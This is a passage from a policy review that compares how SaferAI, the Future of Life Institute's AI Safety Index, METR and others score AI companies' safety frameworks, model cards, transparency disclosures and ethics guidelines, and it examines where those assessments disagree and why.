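| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |

No company reached 50% in any group, but some low-scoring frameworks contain strong passages. Naver came eleventh overall but scored 90% on board oversight, tying with OpenAI for the best score, because its framework leaves final decisions to the board or its risk committee. Board oversight carries 2.5% of the total weight, so this score contributed 2.25 of Naver's 10 points.

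Amazon scored highest for protecting its models from theft, at 74%, after describing its security in nearly three pages, down to the encryption standards. xAI wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards" and got 0%. The gap shows how much each company wrote about security, and is weaker evidence about which company's models are harder to steal.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they checked whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is good. A company could score well for setting thresholds that are too high to catch a dangerous model, or for promising audits by people who lack the expertise. It could also score well and then break its promises. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results.

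### Gaps in nearly every framework

Most frameworks cover two to four kinds of risk, usually including weapons and hacking. Nine of the twelve companies scored 0% for looking for kinds of risk that nobody has listed yet, and the other three scored at most 10%. OpenAI once promised to do this in the beta version of its framework, which included a "dedicated workstream" for finding and adding new categories of risk.

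At least at Anthropic, the gap remained after the study. According to the Future of Life Institute's evidence from mid-2026, neither of Anthropic's two current policies specified a way to look for new kinds of risk before releasing a model.

No company stated how much risk it would accept as a combination of severity and probability, though some defined severity. OpenAI considers harm severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. xAI set its threshold at more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The compliance framework that Anthropic publishes alongside its voluntary policy uses more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

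These definitions leave out what probability of such a disaster a company would accept. A company willing to accept a 10% chance and one willing to accept a one-in-a-million chance could publish the same definition.

Frameworks also contain few safeguards against loss of control, and their median score in this area was 6%. Companies mostly described research they were doing or hoped to do. OpenAI listed properties a safe model should have, such as being unable to carry out tasks autonomously, but gave no measurable test for them. Stelling and colleagues accept that this may reflect honest uncertainty, since nobody yet knows which safeguards would work. But an outsider cannot tell from these passages whether a company is prepared.

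The same is true of safeguards against misuse. No company scored above 10% for setting a standard such as a promise that fewer than 1% of attempts to get around its filters will succeed.

In governance, seven of the twelve companies scored 0% for internal audit, and only G42 described a formal management-level risk committee. All twelve scored 0% for promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators publish. A company with a low score on that item may still follow the practice. Anthropic, for example, cannot veto reports by the METR staff who work with it as embedded evaluators.

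### What companies could copy from each other

A company that copied the best passage on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Stelling and colleagues give this figure as 51% in their abstract and executive summary, apparently by mistake. The company would score 47%, 39%, 54% and 75% on the four groups of criteria, which average 54%. Replacing the 39% for risk analysis with 28%, the highest score any single company got in that group, gives an average of 51%.

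The ceilings are more informative than the overall figure. In governance, a company that copied the best passages would score 75%, compared with a median of 20%. Banks, airlines and nuclear plants have had risk committees and internal auditors for decades, and some AI companies have already written similar arrangements into their frameworks, so the others could do so now.

A company that copied everything it could from other companies' frameworks would still score at most 39% on risk analysis, possibly because nobody has worked out how to calculate these risks. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies may not be adopting governance practices that already exist, while risk analysis may need new methods. If so, a low governance score deserves more criticism than a low risk analysis score.

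The ceilings are probably a little too high, because taking the best of twelve scores tends to select scores that were too generous. If all twelve companies deserve the same mark on a criterion, and the scorers are too generous to each company one time in ten, there is a 72% chance that at least one company gets too high a mark. That mark then becomes the ceiling.

On 16 of the 65 criteria, the top score went to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues consider the leading developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). The leading developers could learn from these companies. But some of the top-scoring passages may have been easy to write, because a company whose models are far from any dangerous threshold can promise a great deal without expecting to have to do it.

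### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute published the fourth edition of its AI Safety Index in July 2026. It covers nine companies and has 37 indicators in six domains: safety frameworks, risk assessment, current harms, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing.

The Institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a survey of 35 questions. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered. Seven experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded the companies in the domains they knew best, choosing their own weights for the indicators. The Institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain and then averaged the six domain grades.

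| Company | Overall grade | Average (A+ = 4.3) | Grade for safety frameworks | Own framework? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | Yes |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | No |

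The averages are more informative than the letter grades because the Institute appears to round down. Anthropic's 2.66 is just below the 2.7 needed for a B-, so it becomes a C+. The Institute reports that no company scored above a C+ and that three failed, one each from the United States, China and Europe. Rounding to the nearest grade would change both findings, giving Anthropic a B- and leaving Mistral as the only company with an F, but it wouldn't change the order of the companies.

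The experts judged Anthropic's framework the most detailed and praised its definitions, risk tiers and threat modelling (working out how a model could lead to harm). They thought xAI's framework had useful thresholds but gave nobody clear authority to act on them, which left the thresholds "effectively non-binding". xAI's D for frameworks is only one step above the D- that Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received without publishing one.

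Those two companies got some credit for having dedicated safety teams and for signing Chinese industry commitments. A study like SaferAI's, which scores only published frameworks, would leave both companies out. Neither approach is wrong, but a reader who sees "safety frameworks: D-" could easily assume that Z.ai has a framework.

### Promises to pause

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with the Index's finding that companies had weakened key commitments. According to the Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a dangerous threshold. Some had made pausing depend on what their competitors do.

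One expert wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The panel nevertheless gave Anthropic's framework the highest grade of the nine, so a high rank in the Index does not mean the experts were satisfied.

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. The Institute notes that these statements apply only if several leading companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time under verifiable terms. The statements also don't specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

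Even before these changes, it was hard to tell how many frameworks promised to halt development. The 9 December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements* reports that eight of twelve frameworks set conditions for doing so. Stelling and colleagues scored the same twelve companies on whether they had a clear policy of pausing development if their safeguards fell short.

| Company | METR: conditions for halting development | Stelling and colleagues: policy to halt development |
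|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 50% |
| OpenAI | Yes | 50% |
| Meta | Yes | 50% |
| G42 | Yes | 25% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 25% |
| NVIDIA | Yes | 25% |
| Magic | Yes | 25% |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | 10% |
| xAI | No | 50% |
| Amazon | No | 25% |
| Naver | No | 10% |
| Cohere | No | 0% |

Much of the difference comes from what each group looked for. METR records whether a framework has such conditions, while Stelling and colleagues also judge how clear and binding they are. A framework can therefore get a "yes" from METR and only 10% from SaferAI, as Google DeepMind's did.

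xAI is harder to explain. It got 50%, the joint highest score, mainly for writing that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". That sounds like switching off a system already in use. METR counts xAI as having conditions for halting deployment but not development, which seems closer to the text. Half marks also look generous for a sentence that begins with "may", and Stelling and colleagues themselves call the commitment heavily hedged.

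### Why Meta and Google DeepMind change places

Five companies appear in both SaferAI's study and the Index. Both rank Anthropic first, OpenAI second and xAI last. They differ only on third and fourth place, where SaferAI puts Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind and the Index puts Google DeepMind well ahead of Meta. Two random orderings of five companies would be at least this similar about one time in 24.

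Zach Stein-Perlman's scorecard AI Lab Watch, which counts safety research and model cards as well, also ranks Google DeepMind ahead. The same difference in scope explains the overall grades in the Index fairly well. For example, Google DeepMind's grade is a full letter higher than Meta's in risk assessment but only one step higher in safety frameworks.

It can't explain why Google DeepMind is ahead in the frameworks domain. For that domain, the Institute used SaferAI's four groups of criteria and drew on evidence that SaferAI had supplied. The criteria were much the same, but the Institute's panel ranked the companies in the opposite order from SaferAI.

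The experts noticed many of the same strengths as SaferAI's researchers. Both praised Meta's threat modelling and the way Google DeepMind linked its thresholds to RAND's security levels. The difference may therefore come from how they weighted these strengths. In SaferAI's study, Meta leads in three groups by a total of 10 points, and Google DeepMind leads in risk treatment by 7. Weighting risk treatment 1.5 times as heavily as the other groups would put Google DeepMind slightly ahead.

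The two groups also read different documents. Meta published a new framework in April 2026, and Google DeepMind updated its own the same month. The experts thought both companies had weakened their commitments to pausing development. Google DeepMind's score could not fall much on this point, since SaferAI had already given it only 10% for its policy on halting development, compared with 50% for Meta. That difference accounts for 1.3 points of the total in SaferAI's scoring, about as much as Meta's entire lead.

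A one-point lead is too small to show which company has the better framework. The agreement between SaferAI and the panel about Anthropic and OpenAI also shouldn't count as two independent findings, because the two assessments share too much. The Index's other five domains offer more independent support, because they rely mainly on different evidence, such as safety tests and whistleblowing policies.

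METR doesn't rank companies, but it lists which of its nine elements each framework contains. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft have all nine. They are also the top six in SaferAI's study, although Microsoft ties there with Amazon, which has eight elements. Cohere has the fewest elements, four, and SaferAI's lowest score.

Counting elements is crude, and METR's list doesn't show how the top six rank against each other. But it supports the broad division between fuller and thinner frameworks.

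### Which gaps depend on the list

How complete a framework looks can depend greatly on the list used to assess it. The same six companies' frameworks all cover everything METR looks for, but SaferAI scores them between 18% and 34%. Microsoft's framework, for example, contains every common element on METR's list but earns less than a fifth of the marks available from SaferAI.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* records that nine frameworks explain when or how often the company will test its models. Stelling and colleagues gave four of those nine companies (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon) 10% or less for the frequency of their tests. The results can differ because a promise to test every model before release is enough for METR's count, while the SaferAI criterion behind the scores also rewards testing again at fixed intervals or after a set increase in computing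 power. Whether these four frameworks have a gap depends on whether testing once before release is enough.

The comparisons differ even more on security. METR found measures to protect model weights in eleven of the twelve frameworks. The median score on SaferAI's criteria for the same subject was about 28%. Wang and colleagues checked whether 16 companies had kept their 2023 promises to the White House. The companies averaged 17% for weight security, and 11 of them scored zero.

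METR recorded whether a framework covered security, SaferAI's researchers judged how precisely it did so, and Wang and colleagues looked for public evidence that companies had kept their promises. Companies have good reasons to hide that evidence from thieves, so the many zeros in that study are a poor guide to how well companies protect their models. Scores for security were also unusually low compared with the other promises. Across all eight promises, the average was a little over 50%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%.

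Other gaps appear only because one organisation chose to look for them. SaferAI lists the missing combination of severity and probability as an omission, and its list comes from industries where such figures are normal. One indicator in the Index is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. Many people who want strong safety frameworks would not expect a company to sign that.

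The evidence is better for three weaknesses:

- **Few measurable thresholds.** No company scored above 25% on SaferAI's criterion for quantitative capability thresholds. METR separately notes that xAI and Magic rely heavily on numerical tests, unlike most of the others. The Index's experts made the same complaint in 2026, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy had asked Anthropic for thresholds that others could verify two years earlier.
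- **Weak independent oversight.** SaferAI and the Index's experts share a list here, but anyone can check the central example in OpenAI's framework, which lets the company's leaders overrule its safety advisers. Coggins and colleagues picked out the same provision with a completely different method.
- **Weaker promises to pause.** This finding needs no outside list. Williams and Freund compared Anthropic's old and new policies and found that its original commitment to pause had gone, as the Index's experts also concluded.

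The evidence on pausing is strongest for Anthropic, whose successive policies several people have compared in detail. For Meta and Google DeepMind, the Index gives the experts' conclusions but little of the wording they are based on.

### Whether the standard is fair

Companies can object that AI risk management is too new to judge by the standards of aviation. Stelling and colleagues partly agree, and they chose a demanding list on purpose. The objection is strongest for risk analysis, where the industry has few good examples to copy. It doesn't explain why seven companies' frameworks include no role for internal auditors, since large companies already know how to set up an audit.

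Another reply is that companies need flexibility. A threshold that seems sensible today may turn out to measure the wrong thing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has also warned that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors use weaker safeguards. Holden Karnofsky adds, in an account of Anthropic's experience, that a rigid rule can put pressure on staff to conclude that a model is safe.

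Stelling and colleagues respond that phrases such as "as appropriate" may be sensible in a working document that helps a company learn, but leave little to check if outsiders are supposed to hold the company to the framework.

Companies can no longer choose only the first purpose. Williams and Freund point out that company frameworks have become a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. The risk of fines gives companies a reason to write less, but Stelling and colleagues are unsympathetic to this worry because frameworks are partly meant to hold companies to account.

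Companies can also defend flexibility more easily when they explain how they have used it. xAI and Google DeepMind both changed their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were scoring them, and both lost marks for vaguer wording. Google DeepMind, for example, removed a figure from its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes. When Anthropic removed its promise to pause, it published its reasons at length, so critics could at least argue with them.

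Companies now revise their frameworks faster than researchers compare them. METR's December 2025 edition and SaferAI's study both used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, and the Index used version 3.2. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, about five weeks after the Index stopped collecting evidence.

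## What audits of model cards have found

A model card covers only one model or a small family of models, so a result missing from it may be in another document. Researchers also find it harder to choose a reference list for model cards than for safety frameworks, because companies follow no single template for cards.

Cards vary widely in length. In 2022 the average card on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, had 191 words. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an online collection covering 28 models from nine companies, lists GPT-6 Astra's at 28,000 words. Strictly, a model card describes a model and a system card describes the whole product built around it, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that in practice each often covers both.

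### Thirty-two thousand cards on Hugging Face

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined the model cards on Hugging Face as of 1 October 2022. Only 32,111 of the site's 74,970 models (43%) had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

Hugging Face suggests standard sections for model cards, but developers name and arrange them as they like. Liang and colleagues therefore wrote software that identified sections by searching headings and text for keywords. For example, it classified a section that mentioned CO2 as being about environmental impact.

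| Section | Share of all cards | Share of the 100 most downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

The software assigned a topic to 89.5% of sections. Liang and colleagues treat this as validation of their method, but the figure doesn't measure how many of those topics were correct. The software also removed tables and images before the analysis, and developers often put test results in tables. Only 26.9% of the evaluation sections appeared to discuss results, perhaps more because the tables were removed than because developers left results out. The low figure for limitations is more believable, since few developers would describe a model's weaknesses only in a table.

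The share of cards with a limitations section was also falling by about 0.3 percentage points a week. The number of models on the site was doubling every 22 weeks, so the decline could have come from newcomers with very basic cards rather than from developers becoming more secretive.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) later examined 100 Hugging Face cards and found evaluation metrics in more than 90% of them. Its sample and definitions differed from the earlier study's, so this is poor evidence that developers had improved. In both studies, the cards contained more information about how developers built their models than about safety. Over 80% of the cards in the later study had nothing on interpretability, meaning how people can understand why a model produces its outputs.

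Liang and colleagues also tested whether documentation affects how much people use a model. One of them, a Hugging Face employee, wrote cards averaging about 600 words for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. The team compared weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, using 92 similar models as a control group.

Downloads of the first 26 models to get cards rose by 2.2%, about the same as in the control group. Downloads of the other 16, which got their cards a week later, rose by 29%. Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the first batch. But Thanksgiving fell within three weeks of both uploads, and the control models went through the same holiday. The larger increase appeared only in the batch of 16, so the experiment is weak evidence that cards attract users. It also didn't test whether anyone used the models more safely.

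### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* covers far fewer developers in much more detail. It scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, worth one point each, about their flagship models. Of the indicators, 34 concern the data, computing power and other resources that went into the model, 30 concern the model itself and 36 concern how people use it. The researchers accept information from any public source, so a company can earn a point for something its model card omits.

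Seven companies chose to write their own reports on the indicators, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six. When the companies saw their draft scores, they clarified, corrected or added to the evidence on an average of 19 of the 100 indicators.

Asking companies for information seems to affect their scores a great deal. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, compared with 25 for the others. Some of that gap exists because secretive companies are less likely to take part. But the averages were much closer, at 4.6 and 3.5 points, on six indicators that anyone could check without the company's help, such as whether it had released the model's weights. The researchers also missed some public information, since an AI agent found additional information on an average of 13 indicators per company.

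The topics on which companies disclosed least were:

- the size, languages and subject matter of the training data (an average of 15% of the available points)
- how much people use the model, and for what (25%)
- the computing power and energy used to train it (26%)
- its users and effects on society (29%)

Only IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, disclosed how much computing power they had used for the final training run. California's SB 53 applies to companies whose models pass a computing threshold, so when companies don't publish this figure, outsiders have to estimate which ones the act covers. In December 2026, Ritchie (2026) was still urging companies to release it, and argued in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that they could do so immediately.

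Safety information was patchy too. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four published risk tests when they released the model. Three published evidence on how well their safeguards worked. None adequately disclosed how much the test questions overlapped with the training data, so readers can't tell how much a high score reflects memorised answers.

Companies were more open about how they protect model weights from theft, with eight of the 13 disclosing their measures. That is a better result than Wang and colleagues found. The two studies covered different companies, but the Index's researchers attribute some of the improvement to companies releasing information in response to the Index.

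### Why the average fell in 2025

The Index's average score rose from 37 to 58 and then fell back to 41, but its methods changed each time.

| Edition | Companies | Who prepared the reports | Indicators | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | The researchers | Original 100 | 37 |
| May 2024 | 14 | The companies | Original 100 | 58 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies, and the researchers for the other six | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new | 41 |

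The rise in 2024 happened in large part because companies were invited to submit reports, which they used to publish new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. A change in the sample explains much of the fall in 2025. The five companies that left after 2024 had averaged about 63 points, while the four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5.

| Companies compared | 2024 average | 2025 average |
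|---|---|---|
| All companies in each edition | 58 | 41 |
| The nine in both editions | about 55 | 49 |
| The seven that wrote their own reports both times | about 56 | 54 |

Most of the 17-point fall in the average score disappears when the same companies are compared, and nearly all of it disappears when the reporting method is also held constant. Individual scores among the seven companies still changed substantially. IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16, while Meta lost 29 and OpenAI 14.

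Even those changes are hard to interpret, because some of the new indicators are stricter than the old ones and others are more lenient. A company can now earn a point by explaining that it lacks some information and naming whoever has it, and several indicators cover only the five largest data sources instead of all of them. Nobody has rescored the 2024 reports with the 2025 indicators, which would show how much the new indicators affect the scores.

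Some companies did become more secretive. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), but in 2025 it gave no figure for its new model. Meta stopped disclosing how many chips it used for training and gave only the type of chip and the total hours. Examples like these are better evidence of a decline than the average, because the company and the question stayed the same.

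### Reporting tests for chemical and biological risks

The Index covers a company's whole business, so it can give only a few points to how the company tests for any one danger. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much more detailed standard for reporting on benchmarks (sets of questions or tasks) that measure whether a model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon.

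McCaslin and colleagues developed STREAM's 28 criteria with 23 experts. A report should explain why the test is relevant, how the testers wrote and graded it, how they tried to get the model's best performance, how well the model did, how human experts compare and what the company concluded. A company that leaves out a detail for security reasons can still get credit if an independent organisation confirms that it has checked the information. McCaslin and colleagues stress that the standard measures the quality of the reporting, so a company could fully document a bad test and score well.

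*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, covering OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two of the three researchers scored most tests independently, all three discussed the scores, and the companies' safety teams could then object. The researchers had helped write the standard. It came out after the reports, so the companies could not have written them to fit it.

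At least one report partly met 16 of the 23 criteria that Reed and colleagues counted, and at least one fully met 8. The results for individual tests were worse. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind at most 5 of 19.

None of the three companies met the other seven criteria. For example, none printed a sample question, fully described how it had tried to get the model's best performance, or specified what results would have changed its conclusion. A company worried that a sample question might help an attacker could remove the sensitive parts, as OpenAI had done in an earlier study.

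Some omissions change how readers interpret the results. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other studies and found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The experts had taken a harder version of one of the six tests, so that comparison favors the model.

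OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor, o1, both scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, so o3 seemed not to have improved. OpenAI had used an easy multiple-choice version with one right answer per question. When the test's designers later used a harder version, in which the model had to pick every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had disclosed which format it used, but not that the format might hide an improvement. The designers had not yet published their recommended method when OpenAI released its report.

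### Agents without cards of their own

There are also gaps in the documentation of AI agents, which carry out tasks by using software and websites. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 widely used agents in six areas, including safety, evaluation and how much autonomy they have. It found agent-specific system cards for only four of them. Developers often published results on what their agents could do but no safety evaluations.

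The card for an agent's underlying model can cover some of the agent's risks, such as the model's knowledge of weapons. But tests of a chatbot can't show what happens when the same model has access to somebody's email and bank account. An auditor should therefore record whether a safety result applies to the agent or only to the model inside it.

### Comparing the cards of 2026

Model cards have become harder to compare as companies release models more often. *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) describes a week in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all released new models. It notes that companies often run different tests, and that even when two report the same benchmark, they may use different versions, tools or settings. OpenAI warns that scores from its earlier system cards are generally not directly comparable with its latest scores, because its graders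 and datasets change.

Coders can therefore easily overlook a missing result. Suppose one company reports how often a single attempt to bypass a model's safeguards succeeds, and another reports how often at least one of 100 attempts does. A coder looking for "resistance to attack" will mark it as present in both model cards, though neither has the number needed to compare it with the other.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) lists, for each model, which results companies reported and which the researchers had to estimate. Of the 70 basic values in its comparison, 13 (19%) are estimates. If a table includes such estimates without marking them, readers can't tell that the company left something out. The study treats the gaps as differences in what information is available, and doesn't infer that a company was hiding something or spending less on safety.

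*Evaluation Cards* (2026) combines published results from a shared database and measures how completely companies report them, but it misses results that nobody has added to the database. A company can therefore appear not to have reported a test's results even when they are on its own website. The AI Safety Index grades companies on information sharing, but it relies on experts' overall judgements, so its grades don't show which results are missing.

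### Full sections and long cards

Many audits check whether a model card has a section on a subject, but that section may contain very little. Page 3 of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) contains the introduction, the section on data and training, and the start of the safety section. The training section must therefore be shorter than a page, but a coder would correctly mark it as present.

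Liang and colleagues found disclaimers in 89% of the limitations sections in model cards for the 100 most downloaded Hugging Face models. One example is a warning that the model is not for medical diagnosis. Users can learn from a disclaimer who is responsible if something goes wrong, but not how often the model fails or on what.

Template text can be informative, however. Of the 639 sections on environmental impact, 542 matched text that model-building software inserts automatically, and developers had apparently written only the other 97 themselves. But the software also inserts an estimate of the model's carbon emissions, which is more useful than a general statement of concern for the environment.

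A high score can include answers that give little information. Writer got full marks on the Index's indicators about usage and IBM got 80%, though both explained that they lack key information because their business customers hold it. Under the Index's rules, such an explanation can earn the point. This is fair to the company, but readers who see 100% may assume they can find out how people use Writer's models.

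Length is also a misleading sign of completeness. On Hugging Face, the cards of the 100 most downloaded models averaged 521 words and were more likely than others to have most of the standard sections. The link is weaker when large companies answer a list of questions. Anthropic gave the Index the same 15-word reply for 27 indicators, saying that the information is "proprietary and not disclosed publicly". Those replies total 405 words, about twice the length of an average Hugging Face card. Unlike a blank, the reply does at least show that Anthropic had decided not to answer.

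### Results in other documents

Some results are missing from a card because the company published them elsewhere. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic concludes that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low and refers readers to its August risk report for the full assessment. Because the card came later, on 22 September, a careful auditor has to read the report and check whether Anthropic has shown that the report's reasoning still applies to the newer model.

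Companies also describe safeguards by referring to previous models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes the company's overall approach to safety as similar to that for earlier models in the series, and its approach to cybersecurity as building on the one for GPT-5.3 Codex. Someone who reads only one card will miss details that are in another, but reading them all together may lead them to credit the new model with tests that OpenAI ran only on an old one. Recording which model each result came from reduces this risk.

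A card can also change after its release, so an auditor needs to note its version date as well as its name. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), for example, has a change log.

### Late and missing cards

A test result that is published late can look like an omission in an audit. The Index awards its point for risk tests only if the company publishes them when it releases the model. Google did not get this point for Gemini 2.5, possibly because it published its tests late. It did publish some risk tests, since Reed and colleagues were able to score the chemical and biological tests in its report.

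Late results are less useful than prompt ones, because people may have used the model for weeks before outsiders could judge its risks. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 in July 2025 but did not publish its model card until about six weeks later. An audit that records only "present" or "absent" must count a late card as either on time or missing. Auditors can avoid this problem by recording the dates of both the release and the card.

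Studies often leave out companies that have not published a model card. Reed and colleagues chose three unusually detailed reports, partly because some other companies had published no report on their flagship models or too little to score. Their results therefore probably make the industry look better than it was.

Missing documents affect the Hugging Face figures too. Of the cards on the site, 17.4% have a limitations section, but someone who picked a model at random would find one only 7.5% of the time, because many models have no card.

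A company that expects to do badly on a transparency scorecard can avoid a low ranking by refusing to take part, unless the researchers score it without its help. According to the website of *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. The researchers scored six of the companies that declined, but others, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple, got no score.

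SB 53 has made it riskier for developers to publish nothing about the most capable models. But a developer can publish the required transparency report separately from a model card, so an auditor who finds no card should look for that report before accusing the company of breaking the law.

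## What comparisons of laws and government policies have found

Researchers compared AI ethics guidelines before they compared safety frameworks or AI laws. These guidelines are voluntary lists of principles such as fairness and privacy, and governments, companies and professional bodies published dozens of them from about 2016. Two early studies of the guidelines became models for later work on omissions. One of the two also made a mistake that is still instructive, reporting content as missing when it was present.

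### Eighty-four guidelines and their rarest principles

Anna Jobin and two colleagues at ETH Zurich published the larger study in 2019. No database of guidelines existed, so they wrote a search protocol. They found 27 documents through four web pages that listed guidelines. They then searched Google for six phrases, such as "AI principles" and "ethical AI", and found 28 more by going through up to 200 results for each. References in the documents led them to another 17. They added 12 recent ones before they stopped on 23 April 2019, for a total of 84.

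One researcher labelled every relevant passage, and two then sorted the labels into eleven principles. No principle appeared in all 84 documents. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 73, followed by justice and fairness with 68. The rarest were sustainability (14), dignity (13) and solidarity (6).

The counts don't show how much organizations disagree about what the words mean. On transparency, for example, data protection offices and nonprofits mainly proposed audits, while companies mostly suggested technical solutions.

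Jobin and colleagues took their principles from the documents themselves, so their method can show that a principle is rare but not that one is missing. They included only documents in English, German, French, Italian and Greek, and none came from an individual African or South American country. Solidarity may be more common in guidelines they could not read.

### Twenty-two guidelines and one false absence

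*The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2020) looked directly for omissions by comparing 22 major guidelines. It counted a subject as covered only if a document discussed it for at least a paragraph, though a brief mention was enough in very short documents.

Only two guidelines covered the hidden burdens of AI, such as energy use and the low-paid work of labelling data. Two covered cultural differences, three covered whistleblower protection, and four covered the certification of AI products.

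The two studies disagree about which subjects guidelines neglect:

| Subject | Jobin and colleagues (84 documents) | Hagendorff (22 documents) |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 87% | 73% |
| Privacy | 56% | 82% |
| Sustainability | 17% | 73%, grouped with the common good and well-being |
| Solidarity | 7% | 50%, grouped with inclusion and social cohesion |

Much of the difference in the last two rows probably comes from how the researchers defined their categories. Jobin and colleagues counted inclusion as part of justice, which left little in the category for solidarity. Neither set of categories is wrong, but solidarity ranked as the rarest principle partly because of how Jobin and colleagues defined theirs. The samples also differ, because Hagendorff chose guidelines meant to cover the whole field.

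Hagendorff also wrongly reports that none of the guidelines discussed artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. One of the 22 documents is OpenAI's charter, which is about making AGI benefit humanity. Another is the Asilomar principles, under which developers should plan for catastrophic and existential risks. Both have fewer than 700 words, so even a brief mention should have counted. The study's table of subjects has no row for AGI, so readers cannot see how the mistake happened.

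In a preprint of the same paper, Hagendorff (2019) called this supposed omission the most striking of all, but the published version treats it as justifiable because AGI was "purely speculative". Many companies and legislatures now write policies about the severe risks of advanced AI, so the omission would be harder to defend today.

The preprint covered 21 guidelines. Adding a 2019 report by the research institute AI Now raised the number of guidelines that covered hidden costs from one to two, and the number that covered whistleblowers from two to three. When so few documents cover a subject, adding one can raise the count by half or more.

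Larger reviews have since confirmed some of these gaps. The AI Risk Repository found that few documents mention AI welfare, and later studies found that most ethics guidelines ignore nonhumans. The environment is still a minor subject in US federal documents about AI, which rarely discuss how AI might harm it.

AI rules seem to cover whistleblowing more often than they used to, at least for the most capable models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that most of the frontier AI rules it examined include whistleblower protections. These rules are different documents from the early guidelines, so the comparison does not show that anyone corrected the earlier omission.

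### US federal documents and the sectors at risk

A newer kind of study compares the topics governments write about with experts' concerns. In September 2026, Hung and colleagues examined 684 US federal documents on AI, both proposed and enacted, whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. They took the documents from the AGORA archive, along with a language model's labels for 24 risks and 14 economic sectors.

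The researchers measured breadth, the share of documents that mention a subject, and depth, the share of those documents that describe specific measures in some detail. The two can differ a lot. Security weaknesses in AI systems had the greatest breadth of any risk, with mentions in 332 documents (49%), but only 73 of those (22%) gave detail. Toxic content had the greatest depth, with detail in 17 (45%) of the 38 documents that mentioned it.

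Environmental harm appeared in 38 documents, two of which covered it in detail. Nine documents mentioned the risks that arise when many AI systems interact, and none mentioned AI welfare.

Hung and colleagues then brought in a survey in which 272 experts rated how vulnerable each sector was to each risk, from 1 to 5. They converted each rating to a scale from 0 to 1 and subtracted the share of documents on that risk that also mentioned the sector:

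divergence = (rating − 1) / 4 − share of documents

Finance had the largest divergence. Experts gave it a median rating of 5 ("extremely vulnerable") for 17 of the 24 risks, including fraud, but only 20% of the documents on fraud mentioned finance. A rating of 5 is scaled to 1, so finance's divergence for fraud is 1 − 0.20 = 0.80.

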